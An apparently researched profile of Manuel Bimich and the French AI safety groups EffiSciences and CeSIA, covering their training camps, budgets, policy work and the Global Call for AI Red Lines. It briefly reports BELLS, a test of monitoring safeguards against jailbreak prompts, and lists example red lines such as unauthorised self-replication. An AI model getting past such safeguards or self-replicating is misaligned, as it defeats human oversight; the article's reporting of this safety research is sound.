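# Manuel Bimich: from EffiSciences to co-founding the French Center for AI Safety

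## Manuel Bimich's career and what is publicly known of it

Manuel Bimich is a French organiser in AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and the loss of human control over them. He was active in the AI division of EffiSciences, a French non-profit founded in January 2022 to direct scientific research toward pressing world problems. In 2024 he co-founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, in Paris, with the title Head of Strategy. *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, an issue of CeSIA's French newsletter, describes the organisation as an independent think tank and centre of expertise that works to prevent major AI risks through research, training, policy analysis and recommendations.

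Both organisations have put much of their effort into field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a young field gains researchers, institutions and funding. Their history also includes a connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then acts on them. The documented link is through one of Bimich's colleagues.

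Very little has been published about Bimich himself, and nearly all of it comes from two documents that CeSIA wrote, a 2024 funding appeal and a launch announcement. They are good evidence of his titles but not of how much he did in each role.

### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

CeSIA's 2024 funding page on Manifund, a website for seeking project grants from donors, has a short biography of each senior member. Bimich's is the shortest, with only his title, Head of Strategy, and one sentence about his involvement with EffiSciences' AI division "since its early days".

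That sentence gives no date, but other sources indicate when the division began. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, now CeSIA's executive director, headed it from 2022 to 2024, according to *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026). On the funding page, CeSIA also counted two years of AI safety field-building in France. Bimich's involvement therefore probably dates from 2022 or soon after. "Involved" could describe a paid organiser or a volunteer, and his title at EffiSciences, if he had one, is not given. Nor does the word imply that he founded EffiSciences. CeSIA's launch announcement names Siméon Campos, later of the organisation SaferAI, as a co-founder of EffiSciences and lists him among the new centre's advisers.

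EffiSciences set up CeSIA in the spring of 2024. Florent Berthet, then EffiSciences' executive director, told a would-be donor on the funding page that EffiSciences would remain CeSIA's legal structure until the centre registered as a separate non-profit. Bimich therefore became CeSIA's Head of Strategy within the organisation where he was already active.

The centre was still looking for money for Bimich's post as Head of Strategy. The twelve-month budget on CeSIA's funding page covered seven positions, and his was one of five planned as full-time. CeSIA already had the salaries for its heads of research and policy, and half the salary for its executive director, but it reported no such funding for the heads of strategy and operations. Bimich had the same title in the launch announcement some months later, which suggests that the post was kept, but it is unclear on what terms he held it.

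That announcement is also the source for calling him a co-founder. CeSIA published it ahead of the AI Action Summit, the intergovernmental meeting that France hosted in February 2025, and listed him third among thirteen "starting members", as "Head of Strategy, co-founder". Segerie and Berthet, listed above him, are also called co-founders. The earlier funding page doesn't describe anyone as a co-founder of CeSIA, so the word's absence from Bimich's biography there is not evidence that he wasn't one. CeSIA seems to use the title for something other than seniority. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was scientific director in both documents, and Charles Martinet was head of policy at the launch, but neither is listed as a co-founder. Bimich's title presumably means that he helped set up the centre, in addition to his job there.

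The duties of the job are harder to establish. Neither document describes the post, and a title is a weak guide to daily work in an organisation so small, with eight employees and three freelancers at its launch.

Berthet gave the fullest public explanation of the young centre's priorities in reply to Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models. Nanda had asked on the funding page why so small an organisation was attempting advocacy, technical research and field-building at once. Berthet gave a reason for each activity and said which of them the centre could scale back if it ran short of people. He also described the staffing without naming anyone. A few technical people were working on a single project, he was still recruiting for a policy post, and one staff member worked at roughly half time on public awareness with three or four volunteers. Nothing in the reply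 ties Bimich to the outreach or to the centre's dealings with other institutions, though his role as head of strategy might suggest he had a hand in either.

The launch announcement is the last available source that gives Bimich a title, Head of Strategy. In 2026, Segerie described a team of seven working along three "strategic tracks": AI governance in France, the implementation of European AI law, and an international campaign for red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that governments would agree to prohibit outright. He did not name the team's members. In the spring of 2026, CeSIA's post *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* advertised for a head of policy analysis, someone to run communications, and an operations associate to serve as "right hand to the leadership team", but it did not list the members of that leadership team. Bimich may still be Head of Strategy, may hold a different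 post, or may have left.

His education, any earlier employment, and any talks, interviews or signed articles are absent from the sources consulted.

The public record also contains no views on AI risk that Bimich has stated as his own. In its launch announcement, CeSIA argued that AI safety is at root a coordination problem, and that technical research will be limited by what policymakers and the public understand. But the announcement uses "we" throughout, on behalf of the whole organisation, and Bimich's place on the staff list doesn't show that he agrees with every point. Critics of those arguments are therefore responding to CeSIA rather than to Bimich personally.

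### The other co-founders

The people beside Bimich left a much fuller record, and it shows which parts of the work belonged to somebody else.

Segerie is the best documented of them, partly because he has published a detailed CV. By his own account, he took an engineering degree at the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées, then a master's in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay, an elite public institution. He spent a year as chief technology officer of a startup that built a search engine for scientific literature before taking over the AI safety unit at EffiSciences, where he taught university courses, organised hackathons and supervised student research. He also calls himself the founder of ML4Good, a ten-day residential course in technical AI safety, and says he designed its curriculum and led its first sessions in France. These are his own claims, but on the 2024 funding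 page CeSIA also credited him with coordinating most of EffiSciences' AI activities. Whatever Bimich contributed to the unit in its early days, Segerie was the one running it.

Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, works on research, teaching and policy. According to his profile on the OECD website, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, he leads the centre's research and education. His technical interests include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Segerie says he is scientific director and co-author of the centre's textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, and contributed to all three drafting rounds of the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. He also says he initiated and co-leads the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal with more than 200 signatories,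 including twelve Nobel laureates. He leads the team along three tracks that he calls "strategic". He evidently does much of the strategy himself, which makes it even harder to tell where Bimich's part began.

Berthet ran the organisation's affairs. The 2024 funding page lists him as head of operations, and the launch announcement lists him as chief operating officer. In between, he dealt with donors and told them how to label gifts so that the money reached CeSIA. According to his CeSIA biography, he had earlier co-founded and run Effective Altruism France. He later led EffiSciences, the non-profit from which CeSIA grew, and this is the documented link between EffiSciences and the effective altruism movement. CeSIA still had contact with the movement in 2026, when it advertised a job on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. These links are not evidence about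 Bimich, since colleagues in a small organisation can come to the same work for different reasons, and no source consulted connects him with effective altruism in his own right.

Alexandre Variengien was the group's researcher. According to CeSIA's funding page, he had been a research manager during an internship at Redwood Research, an American AI safety laboratory, and had written his master's thesis at Conjecture, an AI company in London. He was also second author of a well-known interpretability paper on how a small language model predicts which of two names in a sentence comes next. At CeSIA he became head of research. According to his profile on the OECD's site, he is in charge of BELLS, a set of tests for software meant to catch misuse or misbehaviour in a language model. Bimich is not among the four authors Segerie lists for the paper that introduced BELLS, who are Diego Dorn, Variengien,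 Segerie himself and Corruble.

Variengien's position had changed by the time of the launch announcement. CeSIA still called him a co-founder but listed him as an outside collaborator, and it described Dorn as the main contributor to BELLS. The undated OECD profile probably reflects the earlier arrangement. The other three co-founders were on staff at the launch. Segerie was executive director, Berthet was in charge of operations, and Bimich was the only one whose duties CeSIA did not describe.

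## EffiSciences and the case for training students first

The AI division in which Bimich was active spent its first year mostly on teaching. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Segerie and Berthet, June 2023) explains why and describes the programmes and their results. At the time, EffiSciences had four employees and about twenty volunteers, and also worked on biological risks and climate change. Segerie and Berthet later co-founded CeSIA with Bimich. He is not among the paper's authors or the five helpers they name, and no source consulted credits him with a particular programme.

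### The argument for students

The unit's case started from the claim that France had many able students, but most of the best had never heard of the most serious risks from AI. If so, a small group could achieve a lot by telling them. Where strong students already know the subject, most of the people a recruiter meets would have entered the field anyway, but in France in 2022 a single course might be the only reason a student considered it. The students were also easy to find. CeSIA later wrote that the MVA, the master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay that Segerie had taken, takes in the majority of French AI talent.

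The second part of the case concerned universities. Dana and colleagues observed that AI ethics already had academic approval, so professors could easily teach it and get support for research on it. They thought the most scientifically grounded work in AI safety could win the same approval. Students could then enter the field without giving up an academic career. Accredited courses were a way to start, because they would show that good departments were willing to teach the subject.

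The unit used the name "ExTRA pipeline" for its theory of change, which explained how these activities would lead to safer AI. A student would first learn that the risks exist (exposure), then gain the skills to work on them (technical upskilling), then do research. The last step was alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. By mid-2023 the unit had worked mostly on exposure and upskilling. It wanted to play a larger part in research, through interns and research posts, and meant to leave the final steps, especially promoting concrete governance measures, to other organisations. Dana and colleagues don't say why the unit began where it did, but a mostly volunteer group can run a course or a camp long before it can pay and supervise researchers.

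They concluded from their teaching that much of the value of their activities came from getting people started, and in particular from convincing them that they could do meaningful work within two years. They also advised other organisers to concentrate on very few people, because internships and doctoral places were so scarce that only exceptionally able or motivated students would get them.

### The programmes

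ML4Good was the one they rated highest. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees usually stayed in a rented house in the countryside, and for the first part of the camp they spent about seven hours a day on technical work. EffiSciences' early brochure *ML for Good* gives a timetable. On the first day after arrival, participants learned PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, and used it to build an image-recognition network. On the second day they wrote the algorithms that adjust a network during training, then tried to fool networks with specially altered inputs. They spent the third day building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, and the fourth experimenting on language models. The fifth morning was for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the sixth day was for interpretability. The daytime programme covered the AI safety literature only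 from the seventh day. Participants then chose a project and worked on it until the end.

Evening talks and a summary of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used reading course, filled some of that gap. The technical sessions drew on MLAB, a longer and more expensive bootcamp. The unit had cut its own bootcamp to ten days because it believed that most of the effect came from getting people started in the field, and that study groups and hackathons could continue the teaching afterwards.

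The Lovelace groups were an attempt to do that, and they failed. In November 2022 the unit set up four groups of five students, most of whom had already been to a camp, to work on AI safety projects. Each group was supposed to meet weekly and hold its members to account, so that the organisers would have less mentoring to do. Groups that met remotely struggled to find times and soon stopped meeting. Some students ran out of time or motivation once they were on their own. They could ask the organisers for help but didn't. Dana and colleagues concluded that such groups need a weekly curriculum, regular meetings and a mentor at least every three weeks. The failure matters for the camps too, because the unit had justified keeping them short by expecting students to continue studying afterwards. The unit had more success with weekly in-person meetings at ENS Ulm, an elite institution in Paris.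 Attendance at these Friday sessions, which combined a talk, discussion and shared working time, grew from a couple of people to about fifteen.

The Turing Seminar was the academic half of the strategy. Segerie taught it at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA. Its ten two-hour sessions started with the capabilities of current AI systems, then covered the ways they might cause harm, and ended with interpretability. The organisers admitted that the course was not an efficient way to engage people. Many of the best students wanted an internship in France and could find none in AI safety. The organisers valued the course mainly because it gave them credibility with universities and showed that part of the field was mature enough to teach.

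The unit also condensed the seminar into a single training day, which cost about €100 in food. The organisers liked it as a way to find candidates for the camps. They were less happy with their introductory talks because they couldn't quickly tell whether anyone was interested. They concluded that engaging a student seems to require one-to-one contact.

EffiSciences ran two hackathons on how to keep a model reliable on data unlike its training data. Dana and colleagues later thought they had spent too much time and money on them, and would have preferred a "thinkathon" in which students discussed the risks instead of coding. Hosting other people's hackathons worked better. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran international weekend contests, and EffiSciences supplied a room and participants for four of them. EffiSciences' *AI Interpretability Hackathon ENS Ulm* describes one with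 teams of up to six, a report due at one o'clock on Sunday, and an online opening lecture by Neel Nanda. The French teams won three prizes across the four contests, but by June 2023 none had finished and published its work.

The lack of internships was a problem for the whole strategy. Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into research as "clogged" and said that many of the students they had trained could not find a first post. Doing better at exposure and upskilling only increased the number of people looking for one. The unit had taken on one research intern and hoped to open more internships and perhaps a laboratory in Paris.

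### The 2023 results and what they cost

The unit said it had reached 700 students in a year, and that 30 of them were already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. It reported the following for each programme.

| Programme | Events | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 2 camps | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
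| Training days | 3 | 45 | none given |
| Own hackathons | 2 | about 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Talks | several | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| Lovelace groups | 4 | 20 | "did not work well" |

The unit compared activities using what it called the counterfactual full-time equivalent, its own estimate of how much more full-time work in AI safety people would do in the coming months because of an activity. It credited the two camps with 7.4 full-time equivalents. Across all its activities, it counted 43 highly engaged people and 23 full-time equivalents, or about half a working week per person. "Highly engaged" included study and blog posts as well as internships and policy work.

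Some of the 43 were probably the organisers, because the estimate has an entry for founding the unit itself, which covers work that its founders and volunteers would not otherwise have done. It is fair to count that work, but it did not result from teaching students, and it may explain why the total is higher than the 30 students said to be changing career. Bimich could be included, though the report gives no names. It is also unclear how much of the 23 is counterfactual, since Dana and colleagues describe it in one place as work that happened thanks to them and in another as the time the 43 people spent.

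The report's figures allow a rough cost comparison. The camps cost about €900 per participant, or about €32,400 for 36 places, which is about €2,025 for each of the 16 people who became highly involved. The two hackathons cost about €12,000 in total and produced three such people, at about €4,000 each. On these figures, the camps were about twice as cost-effective, which supports the unit's decision to put them first.

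The advantage is less certain than it looks. The hackathons produced only three recruits, and one more would have lowered their figure to €3,000. They were also among the unit's first big events, and many people and institutions first heard of EffiSciences through them. The report doesn't explain how credit was assigned if a student went to a hackathon and later to a camp.

The €900 figure implies about €16,000 for a camp of 18 people, which probably leaves out much of the staff time. Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told Gaspar in a later interview that a camp cost about €30,000 on average and that pay was the largest expense. She thought the earlier camps had probably cost more because the team organised them one at a time. Grants also suggest a higher cost. According to *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp* (2024), by the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy,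 one ten-day camp in Germany received €53,000. Open Philanthropy also gave £82,300 for two camps in Britain. At €30,000 each, the first two French camps would have cost €3,750 per highly involved participant, almost as much as the hackathons. The hackathon figure may omit staff time too, so the camps could still have cost less per highly involved participant, but the factor of two is unreliable.

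A harder problem is that the camps selected their participants. The brochure's first requirement was being "very motivated", and anyone willing to give up ten days to programming had already shown some commitment. A hackathon with 150 students takes in many who are merely curious. The camps would therefore have had the higher success rate even if they had changed nobody's plans. The unit itself advised that the few people who matter are often recognisable in advance. If so, some of them would probably have found the field without a camp. The counterfactual estimate was supposed to allow for this, but the organisers were judging their own programmes and had no comparison group to check the estimate against.

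The count may also be too low because it left out camps that other groups ran with EffiSciences' help. For example, an AI safety group in Lausanne that grew out of the first ML4Good held one in February 2023.

### ML4Good after 2023

Other organisers copied the camp quickly. When CeSIA announced its launch, it counted more than ten repetitions, some with money from the European Union's Erasmus+ programme. It said that a separate organisation under Nia Gardner would take ML4Good to ten camps a year, and it credited a camp in Brazil in July 2024 with starting or reviving four AI safety groups in Latin America. Oliveira spoke of twelve camps in 2025, with only two full-time staff. By 2026 Segerie, who was still teaching the Turing Seminar, put the total at more than 20.

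The new organisation soon attracted larger grants. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 in January 2025, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a later one of £709,496 over two years. The larger second grant suggests that the funder was satisfied with the organisation's work, although neither notice gives results.

ML4Good has since moved away from students. Oliveira said that the board expected advanced AI sooner than it had before and wanted people who could contribute immediately, and that people with work experience were easier to place. Recruiting them also avoids the shortage of internships that had held back the first French students. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) invited people with no technical knowledge to a camp that July. In 2026 the camps lasted eight days and had separate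 technical and governance tracks. For the spring round, ML4Good was especially keen on "early- to late-career professionals". For the autumn camps, ML4Good (2026) looked for applicants who had already taken a first step, such as completing a course, so the exposure that began the original pipeline now mostly has to happen elsewhere.

*Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes the experience of a mid-career project manager with no background in machine learning. The participant left with a working vocabulary, new contacts and a plan to apply for a fellowship, but thought seven days was too short to prepare anyone for alignment research. This fits the unit's old view that camps get people started more than they train them. The camp's effect is hard to measure, however, because the participant had already been reading about AI governance for some time and had found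 the camp on a job board.

Evidence about later careers is thin. CeSIA's count of students reached rose to more than 1,000 in 2024, but its count of people steered towards AI safety careers was "more than 30", hardly different from the year before. Segerie's CV goes much further, reporting that 98% of participants would recommend ML4Good, that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety through ML4Good and CeSIA, and that former participants work at the EU AI Office and the French AI company Mistral, among other places. The recommendation rate measures satisfaction, and the list of employers doesn't show how many people took other paths. Twenty camps of about 20 people make some 400 participants, so "hundreds" of career changes would be a remarkable rate unless many came through CeSIA's other courses. None of these sources reports what became of the original 16.

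ML4Good is now well placed to measure what difference it makes. Oliveira said that each camp drew 130 to 150 applications, and that the team interviewed about 40 people and accepted about 20. The people it rejects after an interview are much more similar to those it accepts than students in general are. Comparing the two groups a year or two later would give a much better estimate of how many careers the camps had changed than the surveys Oliveira described, which go only to people who attended.

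## CeSIA and the case for combining training, research, policy and outreach

CeSIA kept up EffiSciences' teaching but added research, policy work and public outreach, because it doubted that technical work alone would be enough.

CeSIA dated its creation to March 2024 in its launch announcement and to May on its funding page. It didn't explain the difference, but the dates may refer to different steps in setting up the centre within EffiSciences.

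### Budget and funders

The funding page listed a twelve-month budget of $338,000: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses such as offices, travel and computing. CeSIA had already raised $150,000 of this, or about 44%, but had earmarked none of it for Bimich's post. The salary budget was for the equivalent of six full-time staff at about $35,000 each, which is very little for people who could work at an AI company. Of the programme money, $50,000 was for research grants and internships, the kind of first post that EffiSciences' students had struggled to find, and $24,000 was for talks, round tables and workshops.

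The appeal seems to have gone badly. One would-be donor wrote that he could not give through it, and complained of a high minimum, a short deadline and very little publicity. CeSIA found money elsewhere, and in its launch announcement it thanked Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation, without giving amounts. Ryan Kidd, a donor who made grants through Manifund, paid for most of the textbook. CeSIA named no AI company or French ministry among its main funders, which left it freer to criticise both, but it depended on a handful of philanthropic funds.

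### The argument for doing everything at once

CeSIA's theory of change started from the claim that decisions by governments and societies will determine how AI turns out. It believed that many developers and policymakers, and most of the public, were unaware of AI's potentially catastrophic risks. Even a good safety technique may go unused if nobody requires or asks for it. CeSIA therefore wanted to help the public and officials understand these risks, which was work it thought other groups were neglecting.

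Each activity was meant to help the others. Teaching would supply staff and volunteers. Research would give the centre credibility and something concrete to offer public institutions, and policy work would put the findings to use. Outreach would make officials more receptive, since CeSIA thought they were often swayed by the worries of their families and colleagues.

CeSIA gave research an unusual role in this plan, writing that it could create "new narratives" for discussing AI risks. BELLS, its tests of monitoring software, is the clearest example. Every safeguard tested had a detection rate below 34.2% on at least one collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. CeSIA concluded that safeguards were "not ready yet", which a regulator would want to know. But a group that values research partly for the message it supports has a reason to prefer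 alarming results, so it matters that CeSIA published BELLS at a research workshop, where other specialists could examine the method.

On the funding page, Nanda worried that the team would be spread too thin. Berthet agreed that the concern was fair, but replied that the activities complemented one another, that more than fifteen volunteers added capacity, and that trying several approaches would show which ones to drop. He said that field-building was already running well and that BELLS needed few people.

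The reply is reasonable for a first year, but it isn't fully consistent. If the activities depend on one another, dropping a weak one damages the rest. Volunteers are also least able to help with policy work, where CeSIA most needed help. The centre wrote on the same page that this work required people who both knew the subject and had good connections among policymakers, and that such people were hard to find. CeSIA also had to be able to tell which activities were weak before it could drop them.

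### Partnerships and outreach

In its first year, CeSIA held a series of round tables called the Turing Dialogues, whose participants included the OECD, Mistral AI, Mozilla and the Canadian research institute Mila. France's data protection authority (CNIL), cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and national testing laboratory (LNE) also took part. CeSIA gave presentations on AI risk at the headquarters of many of these organisations, and worked with the OECD on how to set numerical thresholds for risk. It also co-organised a symposium in Paris with talks by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned about the technology, and Dan Nechita, who had led the technical negotiations on the AI Act for the European Parliament.

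To reach the general public, CeSIA published an opinion article with Bengio's support and worked with nine French YouTubers as an adviser, collaborator or interviewee. One of the videos passed three million views in a month, and Segerie later put the figure at four million. CeSIA estimated that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. Three million is about 9% of half the French population, but the calculation treats every view as a different person living in France. Some people will have watched twice, and others live in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec or French-speaking Africa. The audience was still unusually large for a video on AI risk, but CeSIA offered no evidence on whether the video changed anyone's mind.

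The evidence that CeSIA has influenced policy is mixed. CeSIA said that the final report on the expert consultation for the February 2025 AI Action Summit cited its contribution eleven times, but the centre later complained that the summit had produced no significant progress on international coordination about risks.

CeSIA also said it was advising the government on a national body for evaluating AI, which it expected LNE to set up. The government did create one, INESIA. According to Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, INESIA brings together LNE, ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and a state centre of expertise on digital regulation, without forming a new legal entity. CeSIA may have helped shape it, but Britain and other countries already had such institutes, and France might well have created one anyway.

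Its work on European rules has had more concrete results. Segerie says that the final draft of the code of practice for the AI Act included some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word. He also lists a contract for 2026 to 2028 to help the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, evaluate the risk of harmful manipulation. His partners are Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and he works on risk modelling, which means working out how a system could lead to harm. Because a public body is paying for this work, the contract is better evidence of credibility than meetings are. It also fits Berthet's argument that technical work would help CeSIA gain access to institutions, though there is no evidence that BELLS in particular led to the contract.

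These claims come from Segerie's CV, which is sometimes generous. For instance, he calls himself an "OECD AI Expert", while the OECD's profile lists him as an "Observer" in its expert network.

### A smaller team with a narrower aim

By 2026 the team was slightly smaller than at the launch, and ML4Good had become a separate organisation. Each of Segerie's three tracks aimed to change policy in a different place: France, Europe or the wider world. The centre continued teaching and technical research through the Turing Seminar, the *AI Safety Atlas* and the EU contract, but neither had its own track.

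CeSIA did narrow its focus, as Nanda had suggested it might need to and Berthet had said it could, but it is less clear that it did so by finding out what worked. In its launch announcement, the centre promised articles on how it judged the counterfactual effect of its projects, with quantitative evaluations. EffiSciences had published such estimates in 2023, though they had weaknesses. No source consulted contains equivalent estimates for CeSIA or mentions an activity it dropped because of poor results.

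In the spring of 2026, CeSIA set itself the more definite goal of building, within 18 months, "the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". This would require technical definitions of the risk thresholds, evaluations that don't depend on the companies' goodwill, legal duties to disclose information, and enough international coordination that no company has to choose between caution and survival. CeSIA promised to build this capacity by late 2027, but not to have the binding rules in place by then.

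It argued for this by comparison with banking before the 2008 crisis, when supervisors could inspect some institutions' books but not compel changes, and credit rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose products they rated. The comparison is a strong argument for independent evaluation, and supports that part of the programme better than the rest. Banks did face capital requirements, which set how much of their own money they had to hold against losses, but they calculated the amounts with their own statistical models. A binding rule can therefore fail if the regulated company supplies the measurements, so making commitments compulsory would not be enough by itself.

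### The disagreement with French policy

CeSIA was arguing against an established view in Paris. In March 2024 the government's AI Commission treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity, called for heavy investment in it, and doubted that it could cause human extinction. This position has serious arguments in its favour. A speculative danger is a weak reason to give up growth, and a country that builds no advanced AI will have to use foreign systems on terms set by others.

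President Macron made a related argument at the UN in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wanted every region to develop its own models and computing power, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. On this view, oversight requires technical strength. CeSIA had accepted part of this point when it wrote that France's concentration of AI companies made French policy particularly influential.

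The two sides disagree about how France has used that influence. CeSIA noted that France had expressed strong reservations during the negotiations on the AI Act, and worried that French support for open-source AI would make misuse harder to control. In its spring 2026 newsletter *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI"), CeSIA criticised Macron's promise at the 2025 summit that France and Europe would "accelerate", and French support for delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by nearly two years. It also doubted that the European Commission would enforce the law against American companies.

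The newsletter's main evidence was a poll that CeSIA had commissioned from the French firm OpinionWay. Only 8% of respondents wanted AI development in France and Europe to speed up, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. When asked what should come first, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. Most worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons (78%) and that people could lose control of some systems (75%).

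CeSIA concluded that accelerated development "brings everyone together... against it". The figures don't quite support this, because the 8% and the 42% make up only half the sample and the newsletter doesn't report what the other half answered. They may have been content with the present pace, wanted a slight slowdown or had no opinion. The newsletter also omits the sample size, the dates and the full wording of the questions. Nearly eight in ten respondents favoured international agreements to ban AI uses that threaten human life or fundamental rights, but few people would defend such uses. The poll is fair evidence that few French people want a race. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up to avoid one, since none of the published questions mentions lost jobs or slower growth.

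### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The international track grew out of CeSIA's early outreach. The opinion article that Bengio supported in 2024 called for red lines, and CeSIA reported that every panellist at its Paris symposium was interested in them. In September 2025 CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. The call is the best example of CeSIA's activities reinforcing one another as CeSIA had hoped, because the people it met through events and articles became partners and signatories.

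The organisers explained in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* that AI companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but that nothing stopped a company from setting them too high or not setting them at all. Without common rules, the more careful companies would be at a competitive disadvantage. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, gives examples of what governments could ban, including uses such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and behaviours such as self-replication without human authorisation. A treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, a way of verifying compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

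That openness helped to attract signatures. So did leaving out the word "extinction", which CeSIA said would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The text warns instead about losing "meaningful human control", which the centre saw as the step before most of the worst outcomes. Some readers were disappointed. Gary Marcus signed, but explained in *AI red lines* that he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" and took a different view of what current models do.

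Other readers questioned whether the idea would work. One pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which the campaign cites as a success, had no verification measures, and that the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme straight after signing. CeSIA answered that this was why it was calling for verification, and suggested an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another reader asked where a line on self-improvement would fall when AI companies already use AI throughout their research, and the published exchange contains no answer. That question is harder, because companies could comply with a ban on fully autonomous research by having a person approve whatever the system proposed, while a stricter ban would also prohibit ordinary work.

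The launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations. By the summer of 2026, the website listed more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations. CeSIA's job advertisement cited "11 former heads of state", but the website's total of eleven also includes former ministers. Some of the team had expected the work to take ten days after the Paris summit of February 2025, but it took until September.

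The call asks governments for an agreement that is in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' own plan for that date was less ambitious. They aimed for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states to begin them. The website reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. It says participants at every workshop independently identified the same six dangers, including cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control. All six also appear in some form among the campaign's own examples, so the people running the workshops may have influenced the results.

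Governments have since moved partly in the direction CeSIA wanted. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The group resembles the coalition of willing states the campaign had proposed, though no source consulted credits the campaign with it.

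The United States went in the other direction. In the spring, CeSIA had hoped that Washington was turning towards regulation, after reports that the White House might require government approval of models before release. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that company executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves the same month. The campaign points out that other countries concluded the Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. But several of the companies it most wants to bind are American, and a treaty without the United States could constrain them only through the markets of the countries that joined.

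France then produced its own agreement, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the president's office published on 9 November. The text, also issued as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. This promise comes close to one of the campaign's example red lines, a ban on systems that people cannot immediately turn off. CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The agreement was a limited success for the group because it is voluntary, and CeSIA was trying to replace voluntary commitments.

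On 24 November the UN Secretary-General urged countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That would be late 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. As of early December, no source consulted reported a binding agreement on red lines or the start of negotiations for one.
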